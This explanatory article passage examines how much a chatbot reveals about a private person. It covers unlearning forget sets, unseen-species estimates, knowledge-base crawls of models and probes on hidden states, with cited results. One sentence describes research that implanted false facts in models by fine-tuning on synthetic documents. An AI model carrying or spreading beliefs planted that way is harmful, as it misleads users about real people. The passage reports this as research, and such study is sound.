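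Kim and colleagues recalculated these products at every step. The product of the requested and the omitted facts was about as large as the product of the requested facts and those about other authors. By this measure, the omitted facts about Jaime Vasquez were no closer to his requested facts than facts about other authors were. The formula holds only for a single small step, so it predicts which sets of facts will be damaged more, but the size of the difference has to come from the measured probabilities.

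So deleting the facts on the Lyon woman's list would probably leave the other facts about her roughly as intact as facts about her neighbours. The test used one rather crude method on five requested facts per author, and a better method might generalise further. Checking whether even the requested facts are really gone would require separate attempts to recover them.

### Asking a model to forget what it never learned

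The woman's list may also contain made-up facts, which cause a separate harm. In the right-hand column of the table, the request included five facts per author that the model had never seen. The facts in the request that the model had learned became only slightly less likely than before, 0.292 against 0.312. But the probability of correct answers about the other invented authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658.

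The formula also explains this. The gradient for a learned fact points mostly at whatever is specific to that fact, so it overlaps little with the gradient for other people. When there is no stored fact to undo, the gradient instead pushes against abilities the model also uses to answer questions about everyone else.

The researchers found the same ordering in the larger sets from their main experiment. They measured the share of each set that lay outside the planted facts and how much the loss on other authors rose from 0.45 after unlearning.

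| Forget set | Share outside the planted facts | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|
| FreeRecall-QA | 91% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.31 |
| Listing, follow-up and consistency check | 54% | 0.11 |

The consistency check is well worth using because it barely affected coverage but removed hundreds of statements that would have harmed the model if someone had tried to unlearn them.

Under gradient ascent, the planted pairs themselves were not the best forget set. Unlearning from them lowered the probability of the targeted answers to 0.303 and that of answers about other authors to 0.331, so the model lost both almost equally. With the set that the model had helped to write, the figures were 0.372 and 0.621. Kim and colleagues treat the planted pairs as the gold standard that the other sets should approach, so their own set seems to have surpassed it. Perhaps a smaller set of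 short answers trains the model less. With a method that also trains the model on facts worth keeping, the planted pairs did better on both counts, at 0.448 and 0.843 against 0.521 and 0.781. A good match with the model's knowledge evidently helps, but other factors also affect the outcome.

They repeated the comparison on CLEAR, a version of TOFU with invented faces, using a model that can read images. That model's answers about its authors were much weaker to begin with, with a ROUGE-L of 0.402, and the results were noisier. They also tried ten real public figures from RWKU. Under gradient ascent, their set lowered the score on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.060, and the RWKU-style set lowered it almost as far, to 0.065. The difference was larger only when they trained the model to reply that it doesn't know, with scores of 0.368 for their set and 0.525 for the RWKU-style set.

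### An outside list or the model's own

An encyclopedia is the obvious alternative to asking the model. *Opt-Out* (2024) takes 15,651 forget samples about 20 real entities from Wikipedia, on the grounds that models have usually memorised popular pages. This avoids the model's omissions, but it can include facts the model never learned, and it doesn't cover people without a page.

Jin and colleagues tested unlearning on famous people, using either the model's own writing or Wikipedia text as the forget set. With gradient ascent on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the score on questions about the target fell from 51.8 to 21.6 with the model's own text, but only to 42.2 with Wikipedia. On Llama 3, the two sources produced almost equal forgetting, but the model's own text did less damage to related knowledge. The researchers suggest that a model's own text is closer to what it remembers, while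 Wikipedia includes much that is irrelevant. The Wikipedia set was also smaller and went through a different number of training rounds, so the source of the text may not fully explain the differences.

A model's own text contains errors. One of Llama 3's biographies of Stephen King dates the novel *Carrie* to 1973, while the Wikipedia text gives 1974. Such an error may not matter much for unlearning if the model really associates King with the wrong year. It matters more to anyone who wants to use the text as a record of what the model learned from its training data.

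Li and colleagues treat repetition as a sign of memory, much as the consistency check does. They prompt the model about an entity several times, keep the items that appear in a large enough share of the replies, and use those as cues for further prompts. For famous people, the resulting sets led to more forgetting than a Wikipedia-based set built in the manner of *Opt-Out*. With negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, the score on questions about the target fell from 0.678 to 0.330 with their sets and to 0.369 with the Wikipedia-based set. But the score for related entities also fell further, from 0.690 to 0.404 with their sets and to 0.453 with the Wikipedia-based set.

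The problem also arises with creative works. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) consider a request that a model stop reproducing a song or a book, where the requester can't tell which training documents are responsible. Forget sets that they assembled by searching for relevant text did not suppress the requested works selectively. A set chosen with knowledge of the final test nearly eliminated the requested passages, but it also suppressed many that nobody had asked to remove.

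Ma and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of coverage. They had a TOFU model write questions about an author, answer them, and check its answers, until they had 20 pairs. After unlearning, they compared the model with one that had never trained on the author, using a statistical test whose result is close to zero when the two are easy to tell apart. With one of the strongest methods, the test gave 0.525 when the forget set was the planted pairs and 0.088 when it was the model's own. They then replaced some of the model's pairs with planted ones, keeping the total at 20. Most methods did better as the share of planted pairs rose, while the model's other abilities stayed about the same. Having the model write a longer set also improved forgetting, but this was an inefficient way to reach the missing facts and damaged the model's general ability.

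## How much more comes out with further questioning, and does it end?

Kim and colleagues asked a model about each author five times and followed up on its answers, but by their strict count they recovered well under half of the planted question-answer pairs. The woman in Lyon has no list of planted facts to check against, so she can only keep asking. She could repeat one request many times and use the repetitions to estimate how much hasn't appeared yet. She could also ask about every name in the answers, such as her employer or her running club, and then about the names in those answers. Researchers have tried both approaches on a much larger scale.

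### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Repeating a request and counting the repetitions is an idea from ecology. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a very simple sum:

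118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

To see where the alternating signs come from, suppose a species turns up λ times on an average two-year trip. The chance of missing it on the first trip is e^−λ, and the chance of catching it at least once on the second is 1 − e^−λ. The chance of both is

e^−λ × (1 − e^−λ) = e^−λ × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

Apart from their signs, the terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times on a single trip. Over all species, the expected number of new ones is therefore the number Corbet caught once, minus the number he caught twice, plus the number he caught three times, and so on.

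If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the weights become t, −t², t³ and so on. At t = 3 they are 3, −9, 27 and −81, so small chance variations in the counts can dominate the result. Statisticians smooth the estimate by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, because the errors from different cut-offs tend to cancel out.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this idea to language models in a method called KnowSum. They use a smoothed Good-Turing estimator, in which n₁ is the number of items seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on:

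estimated unseen items = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k

h_s = −(−t)^s × P(at least s heads in k tosses)

The imaginary coin lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1), and k sets how many of the counts the formula uses.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for everything it knows about a person 20 times and collects 40 different facts. Of these, 12 appear in only one answer and 6 in exactly two. To predict what another 20 answers would add, set t = 1, which makes the coin fair, and take k = 2. The chance of at least one head in two tosses is 0.75 and the chance of two heads is 0.25, so the estimate is

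0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 6 = 7.5 unseen facts

So about 84 per cent (40 out of 47.5) has come out. The 47.5 is what 40 answers would contain, which may be much less than what the weights encode.

### Counting theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones, and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They kept only theorems listed on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases, and diseases listed in a medical catalogue, and they merged different names for the same item. They set t = 100, so their estimates cover 100 times as many further answers as they had collected.

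| Model | Items | Named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Theorems | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | Theorems | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Theorems | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B | Diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Diseases | 763 | 763 | 100% |

The models often repeated themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash could have given up to 600,000 theorem names, but only 100 different theorems passed the check. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had a higher estimated total because more of its theorems appeared only rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary tests can rank models wrongly.

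They say in their summary that models typically express 20 to 50 per cent of their estimated knowledge. This doesn't match their table for theorems and diseases, where the share ranges from 19 to 100 per cent. Of its 36 entries, 14 lie between 20 and 50 per cent and 21 are higher. In their other tests, such as counting the subject keywords of medical papers that a model could find, most shares were between about 10 and 30 per cent.

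### Extrapolating a hundredfold

The larger problem is the choice of t = 100, because Li and colleagues checked the method only up to t = 3. They hid half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the answers and closely predicted how many new theorems the hidden part would contain.

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimators can be reliable up to a value of t proportional to the logarithm of the number of observations, and that no estimator can do better without further assumptions. For 600,000 observations, the natural logarithm is about 13, but the proof leaves the constant of proportionality open, so 13 is not an exact limit. Up to a constant factor, their error bound for the version in KnowSum is about 0.004 at t = 3 and 0.83 at t = 100. For comparison, always guessing half of the maximum possible number has an error of 0.25 on the same scale.

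Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, reaches the same limit and explains that predictions beyond it need an assumption about rare items, usually that their frequencies follow a power law. He also questions whether single observations are independent. Butterflies that share a habitat turn up together, so it is more plausible to treat each day's catch as independent than each butterfly. Items in a list are also related, since a model that has just named one theorem of Gauss may well name another. If each list counts as one independent observation, Li and colleagues had 30,000 for theorems and 3,000 for diseases, which lowers the logarithms to about 10 and 8. Eriksson shows that the basic estimator still works for such groups at t = 1 or below, provided the groups are limited in size.

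The KnowSum results suggest that real answers behave no better than these worst-case guarantees. For Mistral-7B, the estimated number of anatomical diseases (those of a particular part of the body) is 1,723, but the estimate for all diseases, including anatomical ones, is 1,276. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the estimated number of theorems exceeds the estimate for all mathematical results, including theorems.

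This can happen because the weights are large and alternate in sign. With t = 100 and k = 8, the setting used for GPT-4o, the weights are about 8 for items seen once, −26 for twice, 52 for three times and −65 for four times. If four of GPT-4o's theorems had appeared four times instead of three, the estimate of unseen theorems would have dropped from 487 to about 17.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. However, for a fixed k the formula always levels off, whatever the data, so the plateau doesn't show whether a model is running out of theorems. In the example with 40 facts, t = 100 gives 17.8 unseen facts and t = 1,000 gives 18.0, only because the weights have almost reached their limits of 2 and −1. The estimate is much more useful for judging how complete a set of answers is when t = 1, as a forecast of whether asking again is worthwhile.

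### Facts that leave no trace in the counts

Even a perfect forecast would cover only further answers to the same request. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. Rewording a request shouldn't change what a model knows, so the estimate doesn't measure everything it knows.

The method relies on rare facts showing up once or twice. Suppose the Lyon woman's street has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one answer. It will almost certainly be missing from the first 20 answers about her and from the next 20, so leaving it out of a forecast for t = 1 is correct, however many such facts the model encodes. Some known answers do not appear even in 1,000 samples. A fact the model has been trained to withhold has almost no chance of appearing, and a thousand refusals to give her address would add nothing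 to the counts.

Made-up facts cause the opposite error. A model that guesses a birthday may give a different date each time, and each date counts as a fact seen once. Li and colleagues could remove inventions by using catalogues of theorems and diseases, but there is no such catalogue for a private citizen. If 5 of the 12 facts that appeared once in the earlier example were inventions, removing them would cut the estimate from 7.5 to 3.75. She can remove the errors she recognises, but she may have trouble judging claims about what other people have written about her.

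The result is also only a number. She may learn that seven or eight more facts are likely to appear, but she can't ask a company to delete facts she hasn't seen.

### Letting the answers supply the questions

Finding the missing facts requires asking different questions, and a prepared set of questions suffers from the availability bias mentioned earlier. A tester who asks only about birthplaces, jobs and schools won't discover that a model has also learned about people's hobbies, however well the model scores on those questions.

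*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* describes a way around this, the GPTKB method, which produced the GPT-4.1 collection mentioned earlier. The method asks the model about names that appear in its earlier answers, a process researchers call crawling. The first crawl, of GPT-4o-mini, began with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who wrote an early description of linked documents. The model's account of him led to MIT, and within three steps of Bush the crawl had reached the Boston Tea Party and *The Times*.

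The researchers stopped ten steps from Bush, after 27 hours and $3,500. They had asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them, 101 million statements in all. These included 24,000 statements about hobbies and 342,000 about historical significance. The public database Wikidata had no category for either, so a test built from it would have missed both kinds of facts.

But a crawl has its own bias, because it records only what the model lists when given a name. The harbour engineer's model could answer questions about four planted facts that it left off its list. A crawl would have missed all four unless they came up when the model was asked about another name, which is possible. GPTKB has 318,000 statements about who is married to whom, but only 8,000 appear in both directions. Most of the others appear in one spouse's account and not the other's. The crawl matched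 names as plain text and stopped early, so some of the missing halves may exist under a different spelling or in the part it didn't reach. Even so, a person who checks only her own name could miss facts about her that the model gives when asked about her husband.

The prompt also influenced how much the model wrote. The researchers told the model that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. They added this because the lists had otherwise varied too little in length. In the finished collection, 860,000 entities have 10 statements, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others are close to one of those numbers. The total of 101 million therefore partly reflects the numbers in the prompt.

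Another model checked a sample of 1,000 of the statements against web search results, and judged that 31 per cent were supported, 7 per cent were contradicted and most of the rest were plausible but unconfirmed. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined the collection built from the larger GPT-4.1 and still found many inconsistencies and hallucinations, with accuracy significantly lower than earlier tests had suggested.

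A crawl that identifies entities by name alone will mix up two people called Marie Martin and ask twice about one person whose name has two spellings. In a newer version, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*) give every entity a short description and include it in the question, to show whether "Munich" means the city or the film. Their crawl of GPT-5.1 ran for 70 days, cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. Human checkers could confirm 94.5 per cent of a sample of 200 statements. Identifying entities by name alone would have given 2.3 million entities, many of them duplicates.

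More than half of the 1.6 million entities occur only once, so the collection is unlikely to be close to complete. The butterfly formula doesn't strictly apply here, because a crawl follows links and isn't a random sample. Hu and colleagues also expect that many obscure entities and facts are missing.

### How much each answer adds

A crawl can be no better than the individual answers it collects. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) used the GPTKB prompt to ask 20 models about 500 subjects with Wikipedia pages, and checked the answers against facts from Wikipedia and the web, about 110 per subject on average. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most of these facts, 34.9 per cent, with a precision of 64 per cent. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8 per cent, but covered only 8.9 per cent of the facts.

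They then tried to get more out of three models by raising the number of facts the prompt suggested. GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 20.7 to 27.4 per cent and then levelled off, while its precision fell from 77.7 to between 71 and 73 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 followed the same pattern, but its precision fell further, from 68.6 per cent to about 50 to 55. Llama 4 Scout never covered more than 7.4 per cent.

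More reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's coverage rose from 17.2 per cent at low effort to 30.6 per cent at high effort, and the number of subjects for which it gave an empty list fell from 90 to 15 out of 500. Claude could therefore state many of the facts it left out at low effort, and an empty list was poor evidence that it knew nothing about a subject.

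All three models in that comparison did worst on people, out of ten kinds of subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 subjects of any other kind, and it covered only 13.5 per cent of the facts about people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model withhold information. If so, neither asking again in the same way nor making an estimate from the repeated answers would add much for those people.

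### Does a crawl end?

A crawl ends when no names are left to ask about. For this to happen, the model must increasingly repeat names it has already used, and it must give an empty answer when it doesn't recognise a name. If it instead invents facts about unknown names, those facts will contain more invented names, and the crawl may never end.

The GPTKB researchers stopped their first crawl before they could find out whether it would end. Giordano and Razniewski therefore ran smaller crawls, each confined to a single topic. Their crawls on ancient Babylon started from King Hammurabi, and the results depended on the model. For the last three models, the averages are based on the totals reached when the researchers stopped the crawls after 96 hours.

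| Model | Runs finished | Named entities, average | Statements, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

GPT-4.1-mini took about three hours per run and also finished every run on a television sitcom and the German stock index. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 were still running after four days, and most of their output was invented. They made up catalogue numbers and treated them as entities, and they drifted off topic, in one case to the Central Bank of Iraq. Teuken often broke the required format, and once produced a royal name that repeated the syllable "mu" endlessly, with each repetition counted as a new entity.

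*Beyond Questions* suggests why Llama 4 Scout is especially prone to this. The researchers asked three models about 100 things that do not exist, such as the International Airport of Andorra. Llama 4 Scout made up facts for 91 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and GPT-5.4 for 22. Even GPT-5.4 would therefore sometimes add invented names to a crawl.

The prompt's language also made a large difference. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the Babylon prompt in ten languages, the Turkish crawl finished with 412 named entities and the Russian one with 6,016. The Italian, German and French crawls had not finished after 96 hours and kept producing slight variations of earlier names. For example, "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". GPT-4.1-mini is unlikely to know fifteen times as much about Babylon in Russian as in Turkish, so the number of entities in a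 crawl evidently depends a good deal on how the model phrases things.

Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, have since turned the method into a public tool that can crawl any model on any topic and merges different names for the same thing during the crawl. Its largest crawl so far, on Germany, used the small open model Gemma 4 26B and finished after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities and 223,237 statements. Llama 3.3 70B finished its Babylon crawls in German and Italian within three hours each, so those languages don't always prevent a crawl from ending. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished both of its earlier Babylon runs in about an hour, didn't finish within the six-hour limit, with or without merging names. So whether a crawl ends seems to depend on the setup as well as the model.

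The tool also shows how much the count depends on the rule for merging names. It found 662 entities in Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of Babylon with the standard setting and 1,104 with a more cautious rule. Language still matters too. Gemma gave about 64,000 facts on San Francisco in Spanish but only 51,000 in English. Giordano and colleagues describe the result of any crawl as a lower bound on what the model holds. But the total includes claims the model made up, so it can't be taken as a lower bound on the true facts the model holds.

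### Same size, different contents

A crawl may end without having found everything. GPT-4.1-mini's ten Babylon runs, mentioned earlier, all finished, yet any two shared only about a third of their exact entity names. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 or starting from a different entity hardly changed the overlap.

To find out why, Giordano and Razniewski took 20 entities from the first run that seemed to be missing from the second. Five were there under a slightly different name, and two were there but the model had not classed them as entities. Ten were missing because the entity that should have led to them was itself absent, and three because the model had mentioned the right entity but left out the connecting fact. A single omission early in a crawl can therefore remove a whole branch of entities. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had seven statements in two of the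 runs and none in the other eight.

The accounts of single entities varied too. Hammurabi's ranged from 14 statements to 40, and a missing link could not explain the differences because every run started from him. All 14 statements in the shortest account also appeared in the longest, but the second and fifth runs, with 33 and 17 statements, had only three in common. In an earlier test, the GPTKB researchers asked the model the same question about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Fifty-two of the answers contained about 21 statements each, but together they contained 79 different statements, some of which were paraphrases of each other.

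The butterfly method uses counts from repeated runs. Over the ten Babylon runs, the model made 53,320 different statements, of which 32,461 appeared in only one run, 8,121 in exactly two and 1,160 in all ten. Weighting the first two of these counts by 0.75 and −0.25, as in the earlier example, gives an estimate that another ten runs would add about 22,000 statements. The first ten runs together would then contain about 70 per cent of the statements found in all twenty, and an average single run about 15 per cent. Both percentages are too low as measures of content, because a reworded statement counts as new. But a single run could be considered complete only if a great many of the statements that appeared once were paraphrases of others.

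These results show that an account can be incomplete even if the model gives about the same number of facts every time. The length of the list can stay steady because the prompt suggests a number or because the model has learned how long such lists usually are, while the facts in it change. If the woman in Lyon gets 20 facts on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, she should compare the two lists item by item, because a fact missing from one may well be in the next.

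Combining several accounts helps, but she then has to decide what to do with facts that appear only once. Giordano and Razniewski kept only statements that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, which left 12,738 statements. This threshold gives a more stable picture of what the model usually says and probably removes many inventions, but it also removes true facts that the model rarely mentions. For a deletion request, it may be better to keep every fact she can confirm herself, however rarely it appears, and use the number of repetitions as a guide only for the rest.

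Her lists will probably also vary more than Hammurabi's. In the Babylon runs, the overlap in exact names was 51 per cent for the most popular quarter of entities and 22 per cent for those without a Wikidata entry.

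## What do internal states show that answers do not?

Asking again can only reveal facts that the model eventually states. Researchers who have a copy of a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while processing a text. In some tests, these numbers distinguish the right answer from wrong ones even though the model never gives the right answer.

### How a probe works

At each layer, a model represents every token of its input as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from this list. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

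P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model.

To build a probe for correct answers, researchers feed the model many questions with an answer attached, label each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden state at the end of the answer. They then fit the weights that best separate the hidden states for right answers from those for wrong ones. They test the probe on facts not used in training, because it could do well on the training examples by memorising them.

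If the probe succeeds on new facts, the hidden states must contain some information that correlates with correctness and that a weighted sum can detect. The model may not use that information when it writes, though, and a high score doesn't mean that a statement is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic documents to implant false facts. Probes could distinguish most of these false facts from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. If a model had learned a believable but false rumour about the woman in Lyon, a probe might well group it with the true facts about her.

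She couldn't run this test herself, because ChatGPT users can't access the model's hidden states. Only OpenAI could run it for her. Most of the published experiments use small open models.

### Knowledge as a ranking

Because a model's answers vary, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model can rank possible answers. They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question and count the pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

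K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Suppose the harbour engineer was born in Porto. The right answers are "Porto" and "the city of Porto", and the wrong ones are "Lisbon", "Braga" and "Vigo", which makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the scores rank the answers Porto, Lisbon, the city of Porto, Braga, Vigo, only one pair is in the wrong order (Lisbon above the city of Porto), so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The model counts as knowing the fact fully only if K is 1.

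K can be calculated from any kind of score, which makes it possible to compare what a model's outputs reveal with what its hidden states contain. Gekhman and colleagues used three main kinds:

- Output probability: multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer. They also tried a version that adjusts for the answer's length.
- Verification: show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of the reply that means "correct".
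- Probe: use the probability from a classifier that reads the model's hidden state.

The first two are external scores because they use only the model's output probabilities. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. These scores are from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

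| Candidate | Right? | Output probability | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four. When asked to verify the candidates, it rated "Volvo Buses" highly but gave "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. Yet it gave both right answers a probability below one half, so a true-or-false test with a cutoff of one half would have rejected them. K depends only on the order of the scores, so these low probabilities do not reduce it.

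### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues drew their questions from Wikidata and covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. For every question they collected the model's most likely answer and another 1,000 sampled at a temperature of 1. In 64 per cent of cases the reference answer from Wikidata wasn't among these answers, so they added it.

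A fourth model judged which candidates were right. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99 per cent, though most candidates were plainly wrong and so easy to judge.

The probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 14 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. These differences are relative, so a gap of 40 per cent could mean 0.70 against 0.50. It doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the facts were hidden. Verification was always the best external score, so the models could often recognise an answer that they were unlikely to write.

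For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. That figure falls to 7.2 per cent if the count includes only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent and no other correct wording appeared.

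The researchers also used the scores to choose a final answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Sample with the highest output probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
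| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points when it chose among answers the model had produced. Adding the reference answer to the candidates improved accuracy by another 8.3 points, but this requires already knowing the answer.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained least from the probe, both with and without the reference answer. For half of the questions, Gemma's samples included a right answer, but the probe usually failed to pick it. A large gap in K can therefore mean that the probe ranks the candidates better on average but still seldom puts the right one first.

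### Does the probe read knowledge or learn the task?

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may be something easier to detect than correctness. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) summarised how hidden states change between two conditions and used this to answer multiple-choice science questions. On Gemma 2 2B, the method picked the right option 27.6 per cent of the time when they compared right answers with no answer, and 66.5 per cent when they compared right answers with wrong ones. The first version had mostly picked up the change that occurs when any answer follows a question. Search listings also give this paper a nearly opposite title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its wider claim that hidden states beat output probabilities carries little weight.

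Gekhman and colleagues designed their training set to avoid several such shortcuts. If they had labelled whatever the models wrote, most right answers would have come from questions the model knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. A probe could then succeed by recognising familiar questions, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. They therefore used 2,000 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model gave at a high temperature. They also removed overlaps with the test questions. For example, if a training question asked who someone was married to, that person could not be the answer to a test question.

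The 9 per cent is hard to explain if the probe only measured how likely the model was to give each answer. In the training set, the right answers were the ones the model was most likely to give, so a probe that had learned to favour likely answers would have ranked an answer missing from 1,000 samples near the bottom.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise two further objections. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model said yes every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Much of this apparently hidden knowledge was also available from the model's output, since the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the conclusions at 0.89. Valid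 conclusions got a stronger "yes", but the model was so biased towards "yes" that it gave the same answer for invalid ones. Moving the threshold for a "yes" raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost vanished, at 0.989 against 0.980.

A threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, and therefore doesn't change K. But a threshold does mean that a model's wrong answers aren't evidence of hidden knowledge until someone has also checked its output probabilities.

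The other objection is harder to dismiss. Villuri and colleagues found that, when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text did as well as probes or better. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, but not with a classifier that used only the text. The reference answer is always a real person or company, while some of the model's wrong answers may be invented names, so the probe could have gained an advantage by favouring names the model recognises. A tougher test would include wrong candidates that are correct answers to other questions, such as real authors who didn't write the book in question.

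Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the answer's text gives no clue to whether it is correct. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58, close to guessing. On short paths it scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output scores. The probe therefore kept some advantage without clues in the text, though the task tested spatial reasoning, not stored facts.

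The difference between verification and internal measures also depends on the kind of question. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares verification with an internal measure on the open model Qwen2-7B. On three sets of ordinary questions, the two did about equally well, with verification scoring 0.93 to 0.95 and the internal measure 0.91 to 0.97. On questions about popular misconceptions, verification scored only 0.48, while the internal measure scored 0.93. Facts about a private person are probably more like the obscure facts that Gekhman and colleagues tested than like the facts in either kind of question.

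Their definition also makes the size of the gap depend on which prompts and probes researchers have tried. A better verification prompt would shrink the gap and a better probe would widen it, so the 40 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on these models' hidden knowledge. Some researchers would also describe the gap as a failure of retrieval, which more reasoning before the answer might fix.

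Planted facts would allow a stricter control, because researchers could run the same probe on a copy of the model that had never learned about the harbour engineer. If the probe still ranked Porto first, it would be relying on her name or some other clue. Only an improvement after training on the planted facts would count as knowledge of her.

### Ranking an answer is easier than listing it

Even a perfect probe would answer a narrower question than the one the woman in Lyon asks. In free listing, the model has to produce both an attribute, such as her street address, and its value. A direct question supplies the attribute. A ranking test also supplies the value, so the model only has to respond differently to her street than to others.

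A score can also have a high K without identifying the answer. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a question about a spouse has about 8.2 billion possible answers. If a score ranked the right person above 99.9 per cent of the others, K would be 0.999, but about 8 million people would rank higher. The tests used at most about 1,000 candidates per question, so the right answer could come first even if the hidden states contained only rough information about the person, such as her country and generation. But the wrong candidates were the model's own guesses and probably shared many of those traits, which made the test harder than it would be with random names.

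If the woman supplies her street, OpenAI could use a probe to check whether the model's hidden states favour it over other streets in Lyon. The result may help decide whether a fact she already knows about belongs in a deletion request. The probe can't reveal an old planning notice she has forgotten, because nobody would think to include it among the candidates.

For the same reason, the 9 per cent does not measure how much an account leaves out. The models failed to answer those questions even when asked directly, whereas they can state many of the facts missing from a list as soon as someone asks for them.

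### Estimating knowledge from a name

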